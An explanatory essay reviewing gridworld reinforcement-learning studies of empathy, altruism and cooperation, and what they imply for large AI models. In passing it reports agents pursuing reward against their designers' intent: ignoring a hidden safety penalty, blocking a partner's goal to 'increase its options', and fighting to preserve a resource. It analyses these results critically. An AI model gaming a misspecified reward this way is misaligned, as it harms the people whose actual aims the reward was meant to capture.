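# What gridworld experiments on empathy, altruism and cooperation show about moral behaviour in large AI models

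## What is a gridworld experiment, and what would it have to show about moral behaviour?

A gridworld is a simulated world made of squares, in which an artificial agent moves and acts one step at a time. Researchers use gridworlds to study how agents learn and how they treat one another, including whether one agent shares food with another, avoids harming it, or leaves it enough of a resource both need. Some researchers present the results as groundwork for AI that behaves well towards people. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) give a typical reason for this work, which is that as artificial systems become more capable and more involved in human society, it becomes more urgent to understand the natural mechanisms behind empathy and altruism and to model them in machines. In their simplest experiment, one simulated agent could pass food to another.

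The relevance of such an experiment to the AI models people now use for conversation and work depends on what an agent in a grid learns and on what we mean by "moral".

### Agents, rewards and policies

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues compare the layout of a gridworld to a chess board. Their grids are at most ten squares by ten. The agent occupies one square and can move left, right, up or down unless a wall blocks it. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal square and loses 1 for every step. Each run is called an episode and lasts at most 100 steps. The world then resets and the agent begins again.

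A smaller grid, five squares by five, could hold two agents and a single meal in one corner. An agent on the food square can move away, eat the meal, or pass it to the other agent, which then eats it. Eating or passing the meal ends the episode. The scoring is the same, with 50 points for eating and minus 1 per step. These points are the agent's reward, the number it is trained to maximise. An agent that starts six squares from the food, walks straight there and eats on the seventh step scores 43. If it wanders and eats on the twentieth step, it scores 30. If it walks straight there and passes the meal on, it scores minus 7, and the other agent gets the 50 points.

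An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In a world this small, one can write out the whole policy. Two agents that cannot share a square can be arranged in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so a table with 600 rows, each giving an action, covers every situation the agent can meet.

Reinforcement learning fills in that table by trial and error. At first the choices are random and the agent blunders about. Sooner or later it lands on the food and eats, and the learning procedure makes the actions that led there more likely next time. The difficulty is that reward comes late. The first step of a good route costs 1 point, exactly like the first step of a bad one. Many procedures therefore estimate a value for each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They usually count distant rewards for less, by adding up

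r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 50 on the seventh step counts for about 26.6 now, and the same reward on the twentieth step for about 6.8. That difference is what steers the agent onto the short route.

The agent must also try actions that do not look best, or it will never learn what reward they earn. Early in training it will sometimes pass the meal to its partner. Passing earns no reward, so the trained policy does not include it. But suppose the designer changes one number and gives the agent 60 points whenever its partner eats. The same training procedure in the same grid then produces an agent that walks to the food and hands it over.

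When a second agent is also learning, the first agent's environment includes a partner whose behaviour changes as it trains. The first agent may learn a policy that works well only with that partner, because it relies on the partner's particular habits.

Why study anything so bare? Leike and colleagues give two advantages: the learning problem becomes very simple, and fewer confounding factors can creep into the experiment. They also suggest that such worlds can serve as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated world. (They make no matching claim about an algorithm that passes.)

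Their paper also distinguishes the reward, which the agent receives, from what the designers want, which they score with a second function that the agent never sees. In one of their grids, a box stands in the agent's way. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, but the hidden score takes off 5 points if it leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nothing can push it back out. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that were standard at the time. Both learned to collect the reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. The reward would also differ from the designer's aim in the food example if the designer wanted both agents to eat over many episodes but rewarded each one only for its own meals.

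Leike and colleagues left out problems involving several agents, which they found harder to specify as gridworlds. The experiments on sharing and cooperation are about those problems.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of them rest on a puzzle from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) tells it with two bank robbers in separate cells. Each may confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, each gets off more lightly by confessing, yet if both confess, both fare worse than if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call the silent move "cooperating" and the other "defecting". With points in place of prison terms, and the row player's points first, a common version looks like this:

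| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 point each instead of 3. Other numbers create the same dilemma as long as the lone defector gets the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then the lone cooperator. With these numbers, players also score more by both cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 points each per round.

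The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. When the game is repeated, cooperating can score more than defecting. Suppose it runs for ten rounds against a partner that cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects. A player that defects every round scores 5 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 14, while a player that always cooperates scores 3 each round, for a total of 30. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two of the game's discoverers, had two colleagues play a version of it 100 times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection.

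In a gridworld, "cooperate" and "defect" are seldom single actions. An agent may cooperate by leaving some berries on a bush over dozens of steps so that the bush can grow back. The experimenter therefore has to decide which policies count as cooperation and which as defection.

### Six words that are easy to swap

Researchers describe what their agents do with words that psychologists and philosophers use for people, and those words lack agreed definitions. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, checked 273 articles on these subjects from four psychology journals and found that only 70 defined their terms. Some definitions depend on what the actor intends, others on what the act brings about, and others on what society approves of. For example, praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial if the definition depends on intention, but not if it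 depends on results.

The workable way to define prosocial behaviour in simulated agents is by its results, as behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever the motive. An agent that passes the meal to its partner behaves prosocially, even if the partner is behind a wall and can do nothing in return. Passing the meal in that case is not cooperation, because cooperation requires each party to do its share of something that leaves all of them better off.

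Cooperation need not involve altruism. Against the partner in the repeated game, a purely self-interested player does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns it 32 points. Altruism means benefiting another at a cost to oneself and, in the stronger sense, doing so for the other's sake. Philosophers tend to emphasise the motive, while economists tend to emphasise the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He acts purely for another's benefit but loses nothing. Both tests exclude an example from Pfattheicher and colleagues, in which an employee flatters the boss in the hope of promotion. The flattery is prosocial because the boss enjoys it, but the employee's aim is a better job.

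Empathy is a separate concept, and it has two forms. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* defines cognitive empathy as the ability to recognise or infer what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is the drive to respond to those thoughts or feelings with a fitting emotion. Simulated agents have much simpler versions of both. Yoshida and Man give an agent cognitive empathy by letting it observe its partner's internal state. They give it affective empathy by making its own state depend on its partner's, so the agent is worse off when its partner runs low on energy.

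Altruism can occur without cognitive empathy. For example, a person may give to a relief fund by standing order for years without knowing how any recipient is faring. A swindler who senses how frightened his victim is and exploits that fear has cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Conversely, research suggests that autistic people on average have lower cognitive empathy, while their affective empathy is intact or even heightened.

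Affective empathy can occur without moral behaviour. *Empathy at the Gates* (Khalid and Dickert, 2022) cites studies that link empathy to a preference for helping members of one's own group over outsiders, and identifiable victims over statistical ones. For example, someone might meet a sick child, be moved by her, and get her treated ahead of sicker children on the same waiting list. That person has felt real empathy but has wronged the other children.

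Moral behaviour, the most demanding of the six, is acting rightly towards everyone affected, including outsiders, when doing so leaves the agent worse off and earns no reward. The reward has to be absent because an agent that receives 60 points for every good deed would behave just as well if it cared only about the points. Moral behaviour also covers more than kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to is acting morally but not altruistically. It adds that an altruistic motive does not make an act right, since a person can be badly mistaken about what will help. Morality does not always require sacrifice, either. The two bank robbers would be cooperating perfectly if both kept silent, but few people would say that they owed each other that.

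### What "at scale" means

A large model is a language model first trained to predict text, using vast amounts of human writing, and then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. The later training uses examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for finishing tasks, so large models too are trained partly by reinforcement learning.

Gridworld agents are far smaller than large models. The smallest network that Yoshida and Man trained had a hidden layer of 16 units and learned over 25,000 time steps, while developers count the adjustable numbers in a large model in billions. A gridworld agent also begins with no notion of food, partners or fairness and learns everything it does from its reward, whereas a large model has absorbed a great many human accounts of sharing, cheating and keeping promises before it receives its first reward.

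A large model also acts in settings that can't be written out in 600 rows. It answers letters, edits software and bargains with another company's agent. It deals with strangers, children, rivals and people trying to trick it, and its actions affect others who never learn that it was involved. "At scale" here means a large model, trained on human text and then trained further, acting in open settings with many kinds of people and agents.

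### From a shared meal to a moral machine

Suppose an experimenter reports that an agent in a grid learned to give its food away, and a reader concludes that large models can learn to behave morally. The reader has made three inferences, and any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

One step is to infer motive from behaviour, by concluding that the agent passed the meal out of something like concern. This inference is hard to make even about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* observes that people sometimes help others knowing they will be worse off for it. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether the underlying motive is self-interest, and Thomas Hobbes thought it always was. With an artificial agent, the experimenter has at least written the reward and can see it in the code. That leaves open whether a term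 in a reward function can be called "concern".

Another step is from a small system to a large one. A finding or behaviour transfers if it persists in a setting other than the one where it was obtained, and the reader has to say what is supposed to transfer. A table of moves for a five-by-five grid is no use to a model answering a letter. Something more general might transfer, such as a training method or a regularity about which kinds of reward lead agents to help.

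Showing that an agent behaves morally takes more than showing that it behaves prosocially. Gridworld experiments usually measure success by something like how long both agents survive or how many points they collect between them. Suppose one agent takes a third agent's meal and gives it to its partner. If the experimenter counts only what happens to the original pair, the theft doesn't appear in the result. Counting meals also misses lies and broken promises. To reach a conclusion about moral behaviour, the reader needs evidence of how the agent treats others it was not rewarded for helping, in cases where treating them rightly means giving something up.

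## What happens when concern for others is written into the agent's objective?

The agent in the five-by-five grid gets 60 points whenever its partner eats, which is a crude way to write concern for others into a reward. Yoshida and Man did this more carefully by tying the agent's own state to its partner's, and they compared these agents with ones that lacked the link.

### Food on one side of the mesh

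The gridworld experiment is based on one by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh and gave only one of them access to food. The monkey with the food often let the other have some.

The simplest version of the simulation has two agents and no grid. The possessor has food, while the partner has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, an agent at High has a 1 in 10 chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the partner's energy to High. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low.

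The reward comes from an idea in physiology called homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state within limits that keep it alive. The agent has a "drive", D, which measures how far it is from the state it prefers:

D = −ln P(state)

Yoshida and Man set P at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is 0.051 when energy is High and 2.996 when it is Low. At each step the agent's reward is proportional to the fall in its drive. The agent gains reward when its energy goes from Low to High and loses the same amount when its energy drops back.

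They trained the possessor under four conditions:

- **None.** The possessor observes only its own energy, and only its own energy affects its drive.
- **Cognitive.** It also observes the partner's energy, but its drive is unchanged.
- **Affective.** It cannot observe the partner's energy, but its drive becomes D = D_possessor + w·D_partner, with the weight w set to 0.5.
- **Full.** It observes the partner's energy and has the combined drive.

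Each condition had 20 training runs. In the first two conditions, the possessor rarely passed food and the episodes stayed short. In the affective and full conditions, it sustained both agents through long episodes. The affective possessor, which could not tell when its partner was hungry, passed food often and gave its partner more than it needed. The full possessor passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was Low. Yoshida and Man conclude that perceiving another's need does not by itself lead an agent to help.

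### Why the possessor shares

A calculation that does not appear in their paper explains these results. It looks one step ahead and ignores everything after that. Suppose the possessor is well fed and the partner is hungry:

| | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive |
|---|---|---|
| **Possessor eats** | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| **Possessor passes** | 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346 | 0.051 |

Passing raises the possessor's own drive by about 0.294 on average, because it might go hungry. It lowers the partner's drive by about 2.944, and the possessor counts that at the weight w. So passing is better when

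w × 2.944 > 0.294

which means when w is greater than about 0.1. At 0.5, the benefit of passing is five times the cost. At 0.05, the same possessor with the same information would keep eating while its partner starved.

The threshold for the weight equals the chance that a well-fed agent goes hungry at each step, meaning its energy falls from High to Low. If that chance rose to 60%, a weight of 0.5 would be too small and the sharing would disappear.

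When w is zero, passing is always a loss for the possessor. Yoshida and Man say this about the "none" condition, and it is equally true of the cognitive condition, because seeing the partner's energy does not change the possessor's reward. In either condition, the possessor could have learned to share only if training had gone wrong.

The arithmetic also accounts for the indiscriminate giving in the affective condition. A well-fed possessor that can't see its partner does better by passing once the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. That chance is zero just after the partner eats, 10% a step later and 19% a step after that, so the possessor should pass about every third step. A hungry possessor should feed itself first as long as the weight w is below 1. Sharing in this world therefore follows from the weight Yoshida and Man chose. They used 0.5 throughout,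 so their experiments don't show how behaviour changes with the weight.

### Longer routes and guessed hunger

The second world is a row of five squares, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The possessor has to fetch the food, and can then eat it or carry it across and pass it to the partner. Energy is now continuous, falling by 0.003 per step and rising by 0.1 with each meal. An agent's drive is the square of its energy's distance from zero, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A one-step calculation is no longer enough, because the possessor must learn a chain of moves before its partner benefits. Again, possessors with the combined drive learned to deliver food, and the others did not.

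In a third environment, an open two-dimensional field, both agents could move, fetch food and feed each other. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until the other fed it, and rare accidents dropped an agent to that level. Each agent was likely to need rescue eventually, so even a self-interested agent had some reason to keep its partner alive, but agents without the combined drive still did not learn to help.

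In these experiments the simulation fed the partner's true energy into the possessor's observations or drive. Animals have to infer hunger from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent a stand-in for a facial expression: five numbers computed from its energy by the same fixed random function. The possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, and then applied it to the partner's expression. Yoshida and Man repeated the row-of-squares experiment with these expressions, sometimes leaving the decoder in its random starting state. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

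| Decoder | What the possessor observes of its partner | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained** | Expression | 356 ± 29 | | 2,625 ± 499 |
| **Trained** | Decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | | 2,812 ± 368 |
| **Trained** | Nothing | | 2,147 ± 558 | |
| **Untrained** | Expression | 368 ± 31 | | 1,125 ± 802 |
| **Untrained** | Decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | | 1,182 ± 791 |
| **Untrained** | Nothing | | 1,628 ± 795 | |

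A partner that starts at zero and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so possessors in the cognitive condition hardly fed their partners.

With an untrained decoder, the affective possessor had no meaningful reading of its partner's hunger, yet the pair survived for 1,628 steps on average. Yoshida and Man did not expect this. They suggest that it may have to do with energy being continuous, since nothing similar happened in the simpler world, and they call for more experiments. One possible explanation is that even a random decoder produces a number that changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs the actions that lower that number will happen to feed the partner. The very wide interval would fit a mixture of lucky and unlucky runs. It also overlaps the interval for the trained decoder, so the table does not establish that accurate reading helped in the affective condition. In the full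 condition, however, training the decoder more than doubled survival.

The designers built in the drive, the weight and the shared link between energy and expression. The possessor learned how to reach the food, when to hand it over and how to read the expression.

### Guessing what another agent wants

Energy was all that mattered to either agent in those worlds, so the designers knew what to add to the possessor's drive. Two earlier projects dealt with agents whose rewards were unknown.

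Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from the golden rule, that one should treat others as one would like them to treat oneself. They built on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the total reward that each action will bring. Their agent has two of these networks. One estimates the agent's own future reward. The other, which chooses the actions, is the "empathic" one. Training goes through these steps:

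1. The agent takes the action that the empathic network rates highest.
2. It receives a reward, sees the new situation and updates the first network in the usual way.
3. The program finds the other agent and constructs an imaginary situation in which the two have swapped places.
4. The first network estimates how good that situation would be for the learning agent.
5. The program trains the empathic network towards a weighted average: β times the agent's own value plus (1 − β) times the value in the other's place.

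The parameter β sets how selfish the agent is. When β is 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and when β is 0, it pursues only what it estimates to be good for the other agent.

In the first test, a robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the robot is harmed, the episode ends. If the cat is harmed, it leaves the grid. The robot soon learns from its own accidents that the square just below the cat is dangerous. When the robot is just above the cat, the imaginary swap puts it in the dangerous square, so the empathic network learns to give a low value to being above the cat. The robot therefore avoids harming the cat, although it earns no points for doing so.

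Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats, but they also survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. The cat was the only danger in the grid, so a robot that got rid of it early was safe for the rest of the episode. Considerate robots therefore gave up some of their own reward, as they would in many real situations. Bussmann and colleagues trained each version five times. For comparison, they trained an ordinary Q-learner with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat, and it also learned to do less harm. The swap is meant for harms the designer hasn't thought of, since a penalty is enough for the others.

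In the second test, the robot shares nine batteries with a simulated human who moves at random. For each of them, the first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it gets 5.4 points and the human gets nothing. A five-four split gives them 7.4 points in total. They split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. When β was 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

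The designers themselves wrote the code that finds the other agent and draws the view from that agent's position, and this code worked even when the cat was outside the robot's field of vision. They also assumed that the other agent wants what the robot wants. This assumption can fail. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot may earn reward by plugging itself into the wall, which would do nothing for a cat.

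Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, tried to do without that assumption by rewarding a helper for giving another agent, the leader, more options. In the simplest version, the reward is the number of different states the leader can reach within n steps. Most goals are easier to achieve with more options, so a helper can be useful without knowing the leader's goal. In support, they cite a mathematical result that, for most possible rewards, the best policy tends to keep options open.

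They tested this in two small grids. In one, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow hallway, so the leader can get it unaided. They trained the leader first, fixed its policy, and then trained the helper with a horizon n of 1, 3 or 12 steps and a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7.

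With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper stood on the switch in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. With the same discount factor but a short horizon, it stood at the mouth of the hallway and shut the leader out. A dead end offers few places to go, so by the helper's measure the leader had more options outside the hallway. The helper kept the leader from the apple it wanted in order to increase the leader's options. An earlier method, by Du and colleagues, had a similar weakness. It opened the door when it looked two to five steps ahead and left the hallway clear when it looked one or two steps ahead, so only a horizon of two worked in both grids.

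Franzmeyer and colleagues then trained helpers on harder tasks, using a measure of the leader's choice that takes less computation because it depends only on how varied the leader's next action is. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the leader did about as well with this helper as with a partner that shared its reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, which caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because the measure of choice changes at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

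In both games, the researchers computed the leader's options directly from its policy, so they did not test whether a helper could learn from watching alone, which is the method's attraction. The helper also had no task of its own, so it gave nothing up by helping, unlike the robot that spared the cat.

### A concerned agent and a selfish partner

The hungry partner, the cat and the leader had no way of learning to take advantage of a helpful agent. A player of the prisoner's dilemma can. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, used the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. In this game it comes down to points. The agent rates each action by

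(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designers fix in advance. A separate module learns to predict the partner's moves. When it is switched on, the agent also gives some value to actions that would teach it more about its partner.

The payoff table shows how much concern an agent needs to cooperate in a single round. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is worthwhile when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile when λ is above 0.2. The agent therefore needs less concern to cooperate with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates.

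When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose steeply around the value expected from the arithmetic. It occurred in 20% of rounds at a λ of 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

Albarracin and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of concern from that of prediction. They tested pairs of agents with neither concern nor learned predictions, pairs with the prediction module but no concern, and pairs with both the module and concern, with λ set to 0.6. They ran each pairing 25 times, for 100 rounds each time. Neither kind of pair without concern achieved mutual cooperation, while the pairs with concern cooperated in 95% of rounds.

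Yoshida and Man's cognitive and affective conditions showed the same contrast, and here too the design largely guarantees it. The agents looked only one round ahead, and defecting always brings more reward in a single round, so even perfect prediction gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate. Prediction mattered more when the agents could plan. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose λ was 0.3 with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, copying whatever the other player did last. Planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 95%, with no change in λ.

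Concern put agents at a disadvantage in the mixed pairs. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner and fell behind by 4.99 points a round, out of a possible 5. Against a partner that always defects, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated and scored nothing. The payoffs imply this result, since 0.6 is well above 0.2, the threshold for cooperating with a defector. The agent learned how its partner behaved, but its design gave it no way to reduce its concern in response. Albarracin and colleagues regard this as a central limitation of unconditional concern, and they accept that a model with a preset λ cannot show where concern comes from.

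### Taking the weight from people

It would help to have a reason for choosing this number, since so much depends on it. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it in humans. They used a public dataset on 40 people who chose between a sure payment and a 50/50 lottery while in a brain scanner. In some trials participants chose only for themselves, in others they chose for themselves and a partner, and in others the partner chose for both. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

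Mehta and Shah defined guilt as how much more a participant's happiness dropped when their partner did badly because of the participant's choice than when the partner did badly because of the partner's own choice. The difference was 1.118 points, and they used that number as the weight on a guilt penalty for artificial agents. Two agents took turns deciding for both over 20 rounds. If the decider chose a lottery and the partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider's penalty was 1.118 times the shortfall.

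| | Share of decisions that were safe |
|---|---|
| **Weight 0** | 10.1% |
| **Weight 0.5** | 15.0% |
| **Weight 1** | 39.8% |
| **Weight 1.118** | 45.9% |
| **People choosing for themselves and a partner** | 48.4% |

The evidence that the human data produced the match with people is very weak. The standard error of the weight is 7.39, so the 95% range runs from about −13 to 16. That range includes every weight in the table, as well as negative weights that would reward an agent for its partner's losses. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. They trained each version only once, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 may be chance. They also call the weight neurally grounded, but they calculated it from choices and happiness ratings without using the brain images.

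The units also don't match. The weight of 1.118 was originally a number of points on a happiness scale, but the simulation multiplies it by a shortfall in money, and there is no reason the same number should apply to both.

Suppose a lottery pays either 15 above or 15 below its average, a typical spread in this simulation. The partner loses half the time, so the expected penalty is 7.5 times the weight. The decider should take the lottery only if its average exceeds the sure payment by more than this penalty. Safe choices therefore become more common as the weight rises, and a designer could search for a weight that reproduces the human rate of safe choices without using any happiness ratings.

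A safe choice isn't always a kind one. If the lottery pays more on average than the sure payment, a decider who takes the sure payment leaves the partner with less on average. The designers fixed the form and size of the penalty, and the agents learned when to accept a gamble under it.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Many earlier experiments on social preferences let agents read one another's rewards directly, which people and most machines can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, returned to an idea like Bussmann and colleagues' swap. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that prediction to other agents. An agent that has earned 10 points by reaching an open door will predict that another agent at the door also gets 10 points.

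The estimate then feeds into a preference that the designers supply. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome improves. An inequity-averse agent loses when others do better than it, when it does better than them, or both, depending on the weights. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a preference that fixes the balance between an agent's own outcome and everyone else's.

The experiments used three social dilemmas. In Escape Room, a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point, while each agent waiting at the door gets 10 points if it opens. In Clean Up, agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so the agents must leave some uneaten. They can also fire a beam, which loses the shooter 1 point and the target 50.

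With five agents in Escape Room, the best possible total is 17. Agents without a social preference ended up slightly below zero, and inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards reached 17. The results for the other two games, averaged over eight runs, show both what the group earned and what its poorest member earned:

| | Clean Up: group | Clean Up: poorest | Commons Harvest: group | Commons Harvest: poorest |
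|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No social preference** | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| **Benevolent, true rewards** | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| **Benevolent, estimated rewards** | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| **Inequity-averse, true rewards** | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| **Inequity-averse, estimated rewards** | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

Agents can learn to produce more for the group without seeing one another's rewards, but who benefits depends on the preference written into their objective. In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with access to true rewards produced the most apples, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. These agents' objective gives an extra apple the same weight whether a rich agent or a poor one eats it, so it doesn't penalize inequality. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards divided both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly.

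The results in Commons Harvest were less encouraging. The benevolent groups earned more in total than groups with no social preference, but their poorest members were worse off. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, since an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to shoot whoever is ahead.

Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that had no information about the others and received only a rescaled version of their own reward. In Commons Harvest, the group earned 302 and its poorest member earned 31.2, both more than among agents with no social preference. Without this control, an experimenter might have credited the improvement to concern for others.

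The agents learned their own reward models and policies, but the designers chose the preference and tuned its weight separately for each game and group size, comparing 108 candidate settings for the five-agent version of Clean Up alone. The designers also centred each observation on the agent concerned, so that an agent could apply its reward model to another agent's position.

Small changes could undo the result. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards relied on an extra term that predicts each agent's future earnings, because an agent that cleans looks poor just before the apples grow. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, agents that used this term but had no memory earned nothing in Clean Up. They still estimated one another's current rewards accurately, but they no longer predicted future earnings accurately. The benevolent agents still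 earned about 1,280.

In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost a point each time, while the others escaped with 10 points. Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of which agents had done well in earlier episodes and reduced the reward of those that were ahead. The agents then shared the job of pulling the lever but failed to coordinate their turns, and the group earned about a quarter less than the best possible total.

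## Does cooperation appear when each agent is rewarded only for itself?

When Mohamed and colleagues trained agents without a social preference, the groups did badly in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. But self-interested agents do sometimes cooperate, and researchers have varied the worlds, the partners and the agents to find out when.

### Cooperation over many steps

An agent that spares a berry bush over dozens of steps can hold back a lot or a little, and it can watch the others before deciding. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore applied "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. A sequential social dilemma is a world in which such policies have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

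To find out whether a gridworld is one, they build a payoff table from play:

1. They train some agents in settings that tend to produce peaceful policies and others in settings that tend to produce aggressive ones.
2. They pair these agents in every combination and let them play in the same world.
3. They enter each side's average total in a two-by-two table.
4. They check that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, being exploited, and taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be a temptation to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it) or fear (mutual defection pays more than being the only cooperator).

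They tested this in two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple reappears some time after an agent takes it. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. The researchers measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play.

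After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less if apples were plentiful. In the richest settings the apples came back faster than one agent could collect them, so removing the rival gained nothing. (By this measure, an agent that simply ignores its rival counts as cooperative.)

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and neither is rewarded for what the other receives. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising this group bonus or widening the distance led to more joint captures. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

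Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples almost without regard to its rival, but it needs skill to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, but hunting together takes coordination. Both games can produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, so the table alone would not have predicted the difference. Neither game alone shows whether more capable agents generally cooperate more or less.

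In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. This is surprising because in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values later rounds has a reason to cooperate, since its partner can retaliate. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because firing takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

### A commons preserved by fighting

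Gathering's apples always come back, but a real fishery can collapse. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on what the agents left behind. At each step, an empty spot's chance of growing a new apple depends on the number of apples within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
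|---|---|---|
| **More than 4** | 10% | 10 steps |
| **3 or 4** | 5% | 20 steps |
| **1 or 2** | 1% | 100 steps |
| **None** | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |

Twelve agents shared the map, and each learned only from the points it earned by collecting apples. An agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps, but this did not directly change anyone's points.

Perolat and colleagues measured the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how late in the episode they were still collecting apples (sustainability), and how few of them the beam had put out of the game (peace). They needed all four measures because an individual agent's reward is a poor indicator of how the group is doing.

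A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. The group of twelve went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so efficient at collecting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

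The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level because the agents were fighting. They learned to use the beam to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were less scarce. With several agents out of the game at a time, the others could not strip the map of apples. In a version without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. An experimenter who looked only at the harvest and its sustainability might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

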